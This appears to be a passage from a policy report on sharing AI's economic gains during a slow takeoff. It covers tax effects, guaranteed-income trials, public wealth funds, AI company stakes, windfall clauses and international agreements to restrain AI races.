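In the earlier example, a country has a national income of 100, of which 60 is wages and 40 is capital income. If its firms replace workers who earned 20 with AI services that cost the same and come from abroad, the 20 leaves the country, and revenue at the old tax rates falls from 24 to 18. The government would have to double its capital tax to 30 per cent to get back to 24. If the AI company were local, the 20 would become taxable profit, and a capital tax of 20 per cent would be enough. With a foreign AI company, adding a minimum income worth 15 per cent of the remaining national income of 80 would raise the capital tax from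 30 to 60 per cent.

This country can at least tax the AI services it imports. A 20 per cent charge would raise up to 4, two-thirds of the lost revenue, and if the services were cheaper than the workers, local firms or their customers would keep the difference. A country that depends on call centre work or bookkeeping for foreign clients is worse off. When those clients switch to AI, the wages disappear, the clients keep the savings, and the government has no import to tax.

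If profits were divided by where customers are, large markets such as India and Brazil would receive a share, but a small, poor country that buys little AI would receive little. Amodei proposes that democracies coordinate their economic support, because unemployment in one country can spread to others. He also proposes that they help bring AI's benefits to developing countries. Both arrangements would be part of a coalition whose members also agree on security and on controlling the supply of chips. A country that lost its call centres to AI could therefore have to meet the coalition's conditions before it received any help.

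## What income experiments have found

Since 1968, governments, researchers and charities have been testing how people respond to guaranteed incomes. In the best recent trials from rich countries, most recipients with jobs kept them, and recipients worked a little over an hour less per week on average. In Germany, recipients' wellbeing was still higher 18 months after the payments ended, but in the United States the benefit faded after the first year. All of these trials took place where people could still find work.

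### The main trials

Researchers usually pick the recipients at random and compare them with similar people who did not get the money. Any later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, is the effect of the money.

| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Duration | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four US negative income tax trials, 1968–1982 | Low-income families | A guarantee of roughly 50 to 150 per cent of the poverty line, shrinking as earnings rose | Mostly three to five years | Similar families under existing benefit rules |
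| Mincome, Manitoba, 1974–1979 | Families in Winnipeg, and anyone in the town of Dauphin with a low enough income | In Dauphin, about 60 per cent of the low-income line, less 50 cents per dollar of other income | About three years | Other Winnipeg families and other Manitobans |
| Finland, 2017–2018 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month | Two years | Other unemployed people on ordinary benefits |
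| GiveDirectly, Kenya, from 2018 | Adults in 195 villages | About $22.50 a month, or about $500 at once | 12 years, two years or a lump sum | 100 villages without payments |
| OpenResearch, Texas and Illinois, 2020–2023 | 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 | $1,000 a month | Three years | 2,000 people who received $50 a month |
| Germany, 2021–2024 | 107 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone | €1,200 a month | Three years | 1,580 people who received money only for answering surveys |

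OpenResearch, a non-profit, ran the most informative of the recent trials in rich countries, with funding from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, among others. In that trial, 96 per cent of participants answered the final survey, and Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues could check many of the answers against employers' reports to the state (*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, 2024). For the German trial, Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues also had official records, from social security (*Basic income and labor supply*, 2025), but the campaign group Mein Grundeinkommen could afford to pay only 107 people.

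American cities and charities have run many smaller pilots. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 between 2017 and 2025, which paid out $481 million. Only 30 chose recipients at random and published results on employment.

### Employment

Vivalt and colleagues found that OpenResearch recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group, in which 63 per cent were working. In July 2024 they had put the difference at 2.0 points, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024). Surveys alone show a difference of 2.3 points and employers' records alone show 6.6, while the 4.1 combines the two. Employers' records miss some contract and gig work, but the researchers found no sign that recipients had moved into it. The effect grew during the trial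 and may have shrunk again near the end, when recipients did more to look for jobs.

In Germany, Bernhard and colleagues found no difference in employment, but their study had too few recipients to rule out changes of 5 percentage points or less, including a fall as large as the American one.

Finland's trial instead tested the effect of removing conditions from benefits. Both groups received roughly the same basic amount, but people on the basic income kept it if they found a job and did not have to prove that they were looking for one. An evaluation that Bernhard and colleagues cite found no effect on employment, although removing those conditions should have encouraged work. In the second year recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group, but by then the government had tightened the rules for ordinary claimants, so the cause is unclear.

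People disagree most about the small American pilots. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviews more than 40 of them and concludes that cash strengthens employment, because full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 per cent of programmes. The organisation campaigns for guaranteed income and funded some early pilots, and its review includes programmes without random selection. Many of the pilots began as the economy was recovering from the pandemic, when more people would have found full-time work anyway. Corinth and Mayhew, of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, considered only the 30 randomised trials. The average effect on employment was a rise of 0.8 percentage points, but in the four largest trials it was a fall of 3.2 points.

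The large trials deserve more weight. A typical pilot among the 30 had about 150 recipients and 175 people in its comparison group, so chance alone can move the result by about 11 percentage points in either direction. If the true effect were a fall of 3 points, roughly three in ten such pilots would still show a rise. In the average trial, 37 per cent of participants also stopped responding, and in the largest trial, in Los Angeles, 55 per cent did.

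Among the main trials, labour market participation fell most in Dauphin, where the whole town could claim payments. The sociologists David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner estimated the fall at about 11 percentage points and attributed roughly 30 per cent of it to the community around each recipient. It may be easier to leave a job when neighbours are doing the same. Trials that scatter recipients across a large city cannot detect this effect.

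### Hours of work

Recipients in the OpenResearch trial worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, counting people without jobs as working zero hours. Their partners' hours fell by about as much. For every dollar a participant received, the household's other income fell by about 28 cents. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, reasonably cites the fall in participants' hours as evidence against the claim that such payments inevitably make people unwilling to work. However, the article does not mention the drop in partners' hours or the fall in employment.

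German recipients also reported working about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and about 3 per cent of them moved to part-time work, though both changes could be due to chance. Bernhard and colleagues estimate that the government lost about €90 a month in taxes and contributions per recipient, or 7.5 per cent of the payment.

The older trials produced somewhat larger falls in work. In 1985 the economist Philip Robins compared the four American negative income tax trials. Over a year, husbands cut their work by the equivalent of about two weeks of full-time employment, wives and single mothers by about three, and young people by about four. Recipients had reason to work less both because they had more money and because they kept less of each extra dollar they earned. Some families under-reported their earnings to qualify for larger payments, which made the fall look larger than it was. In the Winnipeg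 trial, work fell by about 1 per cent for men, 3 per cent for married women and 5 per cent for single women.

Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure. They found little evidence that people used it to train or to hold out for a better job, as supporters often hope. Wages did not rise, and the researchers could rule out an average gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients in their twenties may have studied more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

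### Spending and new businesses

OpenResearch recipients reported spending $284 a month more than the comparison group, out of the extra $950 they received. Nearly half of the additional spending went on everyday goods and services, with smaller amounts for housing, children, health and durable goods. They had saved almost nothing by the end. After accounting for this spending and the earnings they gave up, about $420 a month is unexplained, probably because people forget much of what they buy when they answer surveys. The German recipients, by contrast, saved about a third of the money and gave 7 to 8 per cent of it to other people or to charity.

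The effects in Kenya were different, because many villagers had lacked the money to start a business. The sample was 14,474 households in 295 villages, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, compared the villages after about two years. Where adults were promised 12 years of payments, the number of non-farm businesses rose by 25 per cent and their net revenues nearly doubled. People did less paid farm work and more work for themselves, so total hours hardly changed. Household consumption rose by only 5 per cent, and almost all of the increase was food.

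Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic*, found that recipients had lost their gains from new businesses but were still somewhat less likely to suffer hunger, sickness and depression. A guaranteed payment can therefore help when work collapses, at least in a very poor place and for a few months.

### Health and wellbeing

In the OpenResearch trial, recipients' stress, mental health and life satisfaction improved in the first year, then returned to the level of the comparison group. Their physical health did not improve. They were 4 percentage points more likely to report a disability, possibly because they saw doctors more often and received more diagnoses.

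By contrast, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) found in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* that cash payments in Germany improved recipients' mental health by 0.31 standard deviations and their life satisfaction by 0.43. The mental health improvement would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about the 62nd percentile. Recipients also slept more, saw more of their friends and felt more in control of their lives. On average, 91 per cent of the overall improvement remained in the surveys 6 and 18 months after the last payment.

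In Finland, recipients rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10 and the comparison group at 6.8, but less than a third of either group answered the survey. Decades after the Dauphin experiment, the health economist Evelyn Forget examined the town's medical records and found that hospital admissions had fallen 8.5 per cent relative to a comparison group, with fewer admissions for injuries and mental health problems. Depression also fell in the Kenyan villages, though by less where people had received a lump sum. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that those households worried about their new investments because they knew no more money was coming.

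The size of the payment may explain part of the gap between Germany and the United States. The American payment raised household income by about 40 per cent and supported three people on average. The German one raised it by 46 to 110 per cent, and a person living alone could decide how to spend all of it. Bohmann and colleagues also point to Germany's near-universal health insurance and stronger welfare system. Poverty alone can't explain the gap, because the American recipients were poorer and the same money should have helped them more.

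The comparison groups may matter too. More than 2 million Germans registered for the trial after a public announcement that recipients would get €1,200 a month, so those who weren't chosen knew how much they had missed out on. Most of the American participants had answered a letter offering "$50 or more" a month, and those in the comparison group did receive $50. The Germans without payments could have been disappointed, which would make the recipients look happier than they were. Bohmann and colleagues checked for this and think it unlikely. The disappointment would also have had to last four and a half years to explain the final survey.

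### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid almost every resident a permanent yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Because coverage is nearly universal, the state has no comparison group of its own, so Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, built a "synthetic" Alaska using data from other states.

The method compares Alaska with a weighted mixture of other states. Suppose 64 per cent of Alaskan adults had jobs before the dividend, compared with 66 per cent in one state and 60 per cent in another. A mixture of two-thirds of the first state and one-third of the second also gives 64 per cent. If employment in the mixture later rises to 65 per cent while Alaska's stays at 64, the estimated effect of the dividend is minus 1 percentage point. Jones and Marinescu chose weights that also matched Alaska's mix of ages, education and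 industries between 1977 and 1981. Their synthetic Alaska combines Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota.

From 1982 to 2014, employment in Alaska was on average 0.1 percentage points higher than in the synthetic state. To see whether the method produces gaps by chance, Jones and Marinescu repeated it 1,836 times for states and years in which no dividend began, and 94 per cent of the gaps were larger than Alaska's. Part-time work was 1.8 points higher, mainly among married women.

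This estimate is too imprecise to prove that a basic income does not reduce employment, though people often cite it as proof. The true effect could be anything from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3. Evidence from lottery winners suggests that the dividend should have cut employment by 1.7 points, which is well within that range. Jones and Marinescu suggest that the extra income did lead people to work less, but that spending it created jobs in local shops and services, which would add about 1 point to employment. The dividend is also small. In 2015 it was $2,072, about a sixth of what OpenResearch paid each year.

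### What this means for a long AI transition

Landry (2024), who supports guaranteed income, warns against treating pilots like drug trials, in which success with a small group justifies giving the treatment to everyone. One reason is that a pilot's payments end. A payment of $1,000 a month for three years comes to $36,000, whereas the same payment for 40 years is worth about $277,000 today at 3 per cent interest. People might take far more leisure with the larger sum. But a temporary payment gives them a reason to take time off now, while the payments last. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

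In Kenya, the promise of future payments affected business growth. By the time of the survey, villages with a two-year income and villages with a 12-year income had received about the same amount per adult, but businesses expanded noticeably more where people expected another ten years of payments. If Americans respond as strongly to long-term payments, three-year trials could be a poor guide to both the good and bad effects of a permanent scheme.

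The money also came from outside. Payments in the Kenyan villages equalled about 15 per cent of what villagers would otherwise have spent, and donors elsewhere provided all of it. Alaska's dividend comes from oil money invested around the world. Businesses in both places gained customers without anyone there paying more tax. A national scheme funded from taxes would mostly move spending from one group to another, and the taxpayers would have their own reasons to work less or move their capital abroad. The negative income tax trials came a little closer to a real scheme, because payments shrank as recipients earned more.

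A fall in work would matter less if AI made jobs scarce. Suppose 100 people want work and there are 90 jobs. If a guaranteed income leads 4 people to leave their jobs, employers can replace them from the 10 who were unemployed. Output stays about the same and unemployment falls to 6. If there were 100 jobs, those 4 jobs would stay empty. In a slow takeoff, reduced work would therefore do the most harm in the early decades, when the economy still needed the labour and most tax revenue still came from wages. This is another reason to start with a small guarantee and raise it as jobs disappear.

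### Life without work

The trials provide little evidence about people who have no prospect of a job. The German recipients mostly stayed in work, and Bohmann and colleagues think this probably supported their wellbeing. They draw on the social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who argued that besides pay, a job gives people a structure for their time, contact with others, a shared purpose, status and regular activity.

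In the early 1930s Jahoda and two colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, yet they borrowed about half as many library books as before and lost track of how they spent their days. But they were also very poor, so it is hard to separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income.

Pensioners are a useful comparison because they also live without work. Sterri, in *AI and the Transition Paradox*, notes that pensioners report being happier than working people, while unemployment is a major source of lasting unhappiness. He argues that pensioners are happier than unemployed people because nobody expects them to work and their friends have stopped working too, so being without a job is not a mark of failure. He offers little data, and the two groups differ in many other ways, including their savings.

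The economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used German survey data that follow the same people for years. They found that the life satisfaction of long-term unemployed people rose markedly when they reached retirement age, although they had no job before or after. People who retired from a job showed no such rise. This strongly suggests that part of the harm of unemployment comes from not working when others expect it.

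Expectations are probably not the whole explanation. In camps in Bangladesh, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues gave some Rohingya refugees paid work and others the same amount of cash without work, and compared both with a third group. Work improved wellbeing much more than cash alone, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay. Joblessness was normal in the camps because the refugees had very few legal jobs open to them, but they still valued having something to do.

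A slow takeoff would at least give expectations about work time to change, as they did when mass retirement became normal during the twentieth century. It would be harder to give jobless 25-year-olds the respect that retirees receive, because pensioners can feel that they have earned their leisure. Students are usually preparing for a job.

### The Family Assistance Plan

Even favourable trial results have rarely persuaded legislatures. In August 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed the Family Assistance Plan, a negative income tax for families with children. A family of four with no income would receive $1,600 a year, less than half the poverty line. The first $720 of earnings would not affect the payment. Each further dollar would reduce it by 50 cents, so payments would end when earnings reached $3,920. Most adults who could work would have to accept a job or training.

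In February 1970 the government released early results from the New Jersey trial, which showed no sign that recipients were working less. The House of Representatives passed the plan in April by 243 votes to 155. It then stalled in the Senate Finance Committee. Conservatives thought it would create dependence, while welfare campaigners wanted a guarantee of $5,500 and objected to the work requirement. Senator John Williams also showed that some families would end up poorer if they earned more, because they would lose other benefits, such as public housing and medical care. The House passed a revised version in 1971, but it also failed in the Senate.

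The trial could not have settled most of this, because it measured how much people worked, while the senators were also arguing about how much the poor deserved, who should pay and how the scheme would fit with other benefits. Unfavourable results may have had more influence. In the late 1970s researchers reported that payments in Seattle and Denver had led more couples to separate. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had helped design Nixon's plan, said publicly that he had been wrong about a guaranteed income. A reanalysis in 1990, long after Congress had dropped the idea, found no such effect, and neither did the OpenResearch trial.

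Other governments lost interest before they had results. Manitoba and Ottawa stopped funding Mincome with most of the data unanalysed. Ontario cancelled a trial with about 4,000 recipients in 2018 after an election brought in a new government. In October 2025, more than 60 per cent of voters in a Hamburg referendum rejected a proposal to hold a trial. In a slow takeoff, politicians could spend years commissioning experiments that resolve only a small part of their disagreement.

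Congress did create one guaranteed income in 1972, from what was left of Nixon's plan. Supplemental Security Income still pays elderly, blind and disabled people with little money. Legislators accepted an income floor for these people because nobody expected them to work. If AI eliminated most jobs, many healthy adults would be unable to find work, but they would have to convince legislators of that to get similar support.

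## How the gains from AI could be shared

A legislature that grants people an income can cut it at the next budget. Shared ownership of the AI industry might last longer, because citizens would receive profits as owners, and those profits would tend to grow as machines replaced paid work. But a national scheme pays only that nation's citizens. To reach everyone else, states would have to reach an agreement, as they have tried to do over nuclear technology and deep-seabed minerals.

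### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or to the public budget. Alaska and Norway built theirs from oil money.

In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution so that at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties goes into the Permanent Fund. A state corporation, whose board the governor appoints, invests the money. The constitution forbids the state to spend the principal, but the legislature can spend the earnings by a simple majority, and the yearly dividend comes out of them. A formula in state law used to set the dividend. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends, and the next year Alaska's supreme court ruled that the formula did not oblige the state to pay. Since 2018 the law has limited yearly withdrawals to about 5 per cent of the fund's average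 value, and a larger dividend leaves less of that money for schools and roads. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, less than half the 2015 figure.

Norway puts all the state's net income from oil and gas into its fund, which received its first deposit in 1996. The central bank manages the fund under rules from the finance ministry and invests only abroad. Money can leave the fund only through the national budget. Since 2001 governments have followed a guideline that limits spending from the fund, over time, to its expected return after inflation, currently put at 3 per cent a year. The guideline has held because the main parties support it; no constitutional clause enforces it. The fund is worth around $2 trillion, or over $350,000 per Norwegian, but it pays for public services and makes no direct payments to individuals.

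Alaska's law has protected the principal of its oil fund but not the dividend, while Norway has relied on political agreement that other countries may not be able to copy. Both also had the advantage of owning the oil before any company drilled for it. Governments do not own AI models, so they would have to buy a stake, be given one or take one by law.

A slow takeoff would at least give governments time to save. If a government set aside 1 per cent of national output every year for 30 years, and the fund's return exceeded the economy's growth rate by 2 percentage points, the fund would end up worth about 41 per cent of a year's output. Spending 4 per cent of the fund each year would then provide 1.6 per cent of output, roughly a tenth of the cost of the minimum income in the earlier tax examples.

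### A public stake in AI companies

Sam Altman, who helped fund the OpenResearch cash trial, now prefers giving people ownership rather than cash. Weeks quotes him in a newsletter as saying that a fixed payment "does not get at what we're really going to need". Knight (2026) reports in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* that Altman favoured public wealth funds or "universal basic compute" in a May 2026 interview with The Atlantic.

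In a 13-page policy paper, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in the gains from AI, along with robot taxes and trials of a four-day week (Cabili, 2026, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund*). OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out how to fill the fund. By July its chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that each leading AI company give the US government 5 per cent of its shares, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts OpenAI's own offer at between 1 and 5 per cent. The shares would be a donation, so taxpayers would pay nothing for them.

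A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would give the public 50 per cent of the stock of AI companies and require firms with other businesses to split off their AI work. Sanders said the public would not pay for the stock. The bill is unlikely to become law, according to Fortune (2026). Altman met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should hold equity, but said he could not support a 50 per cent stake.

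Neither stake would come close to funding a basic income at anything like present values, so the difference between them matters less than it seems. Suppose the leading American AI companies are together worth $5 trillion. A 5 per cent stake is worth $250 billion, and spending 4 per cent of that each year gives every American about $29. The Sanders stake gives about $290. For a 5 per cent stake to pay everyone $15,000 a year, the companies would have to be worth about $2,500 trillion, roughly 20 times what the whole world produces in a year. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* complains that such a fund is either based on hype or far too small to cover the damage, and on these numbers the fund is too small.

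A stake has a clear advantage over a tax on profits because a shareholder owns a slice of the whole company, whichever country it reports its profits in. But the slice shrinks whenever the company issues new shares. A 5 per cent stake falls to about 3.6 per cent after three sales of new shares, each amounting to a tenth of the enlarged total. A company founded after the deal would owe the public nothing unless the law also covered new companies.

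Futurism objects that the fund would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002. OpenAI's paper suggests diversified investments, but a fund that starts with donated AI shares is not diversified until it has sold many of them, and heavy selling would push the price down. The fund can limit sudden drops in payments by paying out a fixed percentage of its average value over five years. If its value then suddenly halves, the payment falls by only 10 per cent in the first year.

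The risk in AI shares is also an argument for holding them. The shares fall if AI falls short of expectations, but most people then still have wages. If AI replaces workers on a large scale, the shares should pay best when people most need the money. This insurance fails if the shares pay little because competition passes the gains on to customers, as in the earlier law-firm example.

Control of the fund may be a harder problem than its value. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the conflict of interest for a government that both regulates a company and owns part of it. If a regulator delayed a dangerous model, the government would lose money. Norway mostly avoids this conflict by investing abroad, which an American fund built on American AI companies could not do. With non-voting shares, the government would have no vote on company decisions,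 but it would still profit from light regulation. Voters who received dividends from the fund would profit too, and a moratorium on AI research would reduce their income.

Some of the company's critics suspect that this is OpenAI's aim. Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that they call its policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". A fund could be a good idea whatever OpenAI's motives, but those motives are a good reason for a legislature to write the terms itself.

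### Allowances of computing power

Under universal basic compute, everyone would receive an allowance of AI computing power. As Altman described the idea in 2024, people could use their share, resell it or donate it. A researcher might run experiments with it, while a retired person might sell it to a drug company.

If people can sell the computing allowance freely, it is close to a cash payment whose size depends on the price of computing. Suppose the allowance is 1,000 hours on a powerful chip at $3 an hour, or $3,000. If the price falls to 30 cents, the allowance can still do the same work but sells for only $300. A government could instead promise a fixed share of all computing capacity. If capacity rose tenfold while the price fell to a tenth, a share initially worth $3,000 would keep its value.

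That version resembles a public stake in data centres, though recipients would also get a say in what some of the machines do. Most would probably sell their allowance, because they need food and housing more than chips, and the buyers would mostly be large companies. The allowance would also be only as secure as its supplier. Weeks warns that such private schemes could replace democratic citizenship with dependence on corporations, and argues for public legislation and progressive taxes instead.

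### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become extreme. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute set out the idea in 2020. They defined extreme profits relative to the world's total economic output, so that ordinary success would not trigger the clause.

For example, a company might promise to give away 20 per cent of any yearly profits between 1 and 10 per cent of world output, and half of anything above that. With world output at about $120 trillion, giving would start at $1.2 trillion, many times any company's profit in 2025. A company that made $3 trillion would give away a fifth of the $1.8 trillion above that threshold, or $360 billion. That is well above what rich countries spent on official aid in 2024, but only about $44 for each person in the world.

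A promise to share very large future profits costs a company little if it is made early. If the company thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of earning $3 trillion in some future year, the expected cost of the promise for that year is $3.6 billion, which its investors would barely notice. In return, it may gain public goodwill and recruit people who care about the outcome. The promise becomes expensive only if the company grows very rich, and by then it could hire the best lawyers to get out of it. It could also move profits to an affiliate that never signed, or reinvest them so that they never appear as profits. A court might struggle to enforce even a well-drafted contract against a company that earned more than most governments.

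OpenAI's profit cap is the nearest thing to a test of a windfall clause. When OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised everything above the cap to its non-profit parent. In October 2025, before profits had come anywhere near the cap, it abolished the cap in a restructuring that the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed. The non-profit received about 26 per cent of the shares instead. Those shares may be worth more than the original promise if OpenAI does moderately well, but the non-profit gave up most of its claim to the extreme profits the cap was designed for. The attorneys general could at least bargain over the terms, because the law made them supervisors of the charity's assets. A windfall clause would need someone with similar legal standing to enforce it.

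### Why share with other countries

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change the weight a person already gives to equality, whatever that weight is. They avoid arguing for any single view of fairness. They call this a "vector field" because it gives a direction of change from many starting points.

Two considerations favour sharing the gains from AI more widely. Everyone alive would bear some of the risk from superintelligence, including people who had no say in building it, so everyone has a claim to some of the benefit. Generosity would also become cheaper relative to output. Paying every person on Earth $15,000 a year would take about all of what the world now produces, but only about 1 per cent if output were a hundred times larger. Someone who cares only slightly about strangers might accept giving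 up 1 per cent, even if they would object to giving up everything.

Even so, the transfer might not happen by itself. In 1970 the UN General Assembly set rich countries a target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. In 2024, after decades of growth, they gave about half that share. A binding agreement made early could help, because countries that do not yet know whether they will win or lose have a selfish reason to insure themselves. In a slow takeoff, the likely winners would become clear over time, and they would then have less reason to sign.

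### Nuclear and seabed bargains

An early attempt to share a dangerous technology failed because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over who should act first. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with the uranium mines. The authority would help countries use nuclear energy peacefully and could inspect them, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The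 Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, required less. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In exchange, they got recognition of their right to peaceful nuclear technology, help in using it, and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament.

Most countries have kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s, but nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003. The treaty was not the only reason for restraint, since American protection and pressure also persuaded several allies not to build a bomb. The treaty's five nuclear powers kept their own promises unevenly. They shared reactors and medical technology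 and cut their stockpiles far below the Cold War peak, but none has disarmed. In 2008 supplier countries agreed to sell civilian nuclear technology to India, which gave a country outside the treaty much of what members had received for agreeing not to build weapons.

Sharing a technology can undermine efforts to restrict its use. The plutonium for India's first nuclear test, in 1974, came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

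The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention had a more ambitious plan for sharing money. It declared the minerals of the deep seabed, outside any country's waters, the "common heritage of mankind". An international authority would license mining and share the proceeds. A company that applied for a licence had to survey two areas of equal value, and the authority would keep one for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. The authority could also require mining companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise.

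The United States refused to sign the convention, and other industrial countries stayed out. In 1994 governments rewrote the mining rules, dropping the compulsory technology transfer, the limits on production and the rich countries' duty to finance the Enterprise. The United States still did not ratify the convention. By the end of 2025 no commercial mining had begun under the authority, so it had shared no mining revenue. President Trump had instead ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law. The countries able to mine the seabed had thus weakened the sharing terms before there was any revenue to share.

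### Proposals for AI

GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* describes three things countries could share: resources such as computing power and data, access to finished AI systems, or part of the money that AI earns. Sharing resources does the most to help a country build its own industry, but it may also help that country build something dangerous. Sharing money is much safer but does less to make the recipient independent. GovAI suggests starting with low-risk forms of sharing. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution and technology transfer with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, which is close to the nuclear bargain.

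The immediate worry for a country that rents its AI from abroad is that the supplier will cut it off. Riso (2026) writes in *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed* that an American order restricting Anthropic's most advanced models showed that Europe could lose access all at once. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from T7, a network of think tanks that advises the G7, calls access to AI "fragile and reversible". It recommends binding access rights, contract clauses that guarantee continued service, and infrastructure that several countries govern together. It also favours small, efficient models, which let a country rely less on somebody else's data centre.

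These ideas have prominent supporters. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July that AI could widen global inequality without international cooperation, as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports. The DeepMind Institute, which researchers at Google and Google DeepMind started, has published an essay titled *The case for global benefit from AI*. But the institute presents its essays as conversation starters, not as Google's official view, so the essay doesn't commit the company to anything. A binding agreement requires countries to give something up, and each has to believe that the others will keep their side.

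### When a state keeps the deal

A simple model shows what that belief depends on. Suppose a state has promised to stay out of the race to build the most advanced AI in return for a share of the gains. It gets s each period if it complies. If it secretly builds its own system, it gets d each period for the k periods it takes the others to find out, then p each period after they cut it off. Let δ be the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. At δ = 0.9, a benefit next period counts for nine-tenths of the same benefit now.

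Complying for ever is worth s / (1 − δ). Cheating is worth

[d(1 − δ^k) + pδ^k] / (1 − δ).

The state therefore complies if

δ^k ≥ (d − s) / (d − p).

With s = 4, d = 10 and p = 1, the right-hand side is 6/9. If the others detect cheating after one period, δ must be at least 0.67. If they need three periods, δ must be at least 0.87, so a government that thinks mainly about the next election will probably cheat.

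| Situation | s | d | p | Lowest δ if k = 1 | Lowest δ if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 10 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Larger share of the gains | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Less to gain from cheating | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Larger share, in a form that also helps a cheater | 6 | 16 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

Benefit sharing works by raising s. But chips and technical knowledge can also raise d, as the Canadian reactor did for India, and in the last row the extra generosity achieves nothing. This is a strong argument for sharing money and supervised access before sharing hardware.

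In the model, suppliers can punish a cheater only if they can revoke its access, and that power keeps p low. But if they might also cut off a country that has done nothing wrong, complying is worth less and s falls. A continuity clause helps if it lets suppliers withdraw access only after an independent body has found a breach.

Slow progress may shrink d. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a state that cheats undetected for three years gains a thousandfold lead over countries that have stopped. If effective compute only doubles each year, the lead is eightfold, and the others have a reasonable chance of catching up. A slow project also has to stay secret for longer before it produces anything valuable.

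The model breaks down if cheating could bring lasting dominance, because the other states cannot punish one that has already won. Suppose there is a probability q that, by the time the others detect the cheating, the cheater has gained a permanent advantage worth 20 in every later period. The p in the formula then becomes (1 − q) × 1 + q × 20. With s = 4, p exceeds s once q is above about 16 per cent, and the state will then cheat however patient it is. Raising s to 6 lifts this limit only to about 26 per cent. During a decades-long takeoff, q could stay low for many years and still be high at the end, so a deal that had worked for 20 years might collapse when it was most needed.

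The leading country must also want to keep sharing its gains. At first it pays other countries to stay out of the race. As they fall further behind, their threat to resume research worries the leader less, so it has less reason to keep paying. Recipients could protect themselves by insisting on assets they would keep if the deal ended, such as shares in the AI companies, with the shares held outside the leader's jurisdiction. Data centres on the recipients' own soil would be harder for the leader to take back, but they would also make it easier for recipients to cheat.

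## What a ban on AI research would have to cover

An agreement not to compete in developing the most advanced AI has to define what it prohibits. "AI research" can mean anything from a mathematician's proof to a training run on 100,000 chips, and the main proposals would stop only part of it. Different proposals would ban the largest training runs, the development of superintelligence, research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train, or the construction of data centres.

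| Restriction | What it stops | What stays legal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on the largest training runs | Training a model with more than a set amount of training compute, the total number of calculations used to train it | Using existing models, training smaller ones, looking for better methods | Better methods make small runs more powerful |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Building or deploying AI above a defined level of ability | All AI below that level | Nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone has trained it |
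| Limits on research | Developing or publishing methods that make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train | Using AI, and most work on safety or narrow applications | Ideas are hard to inspect |
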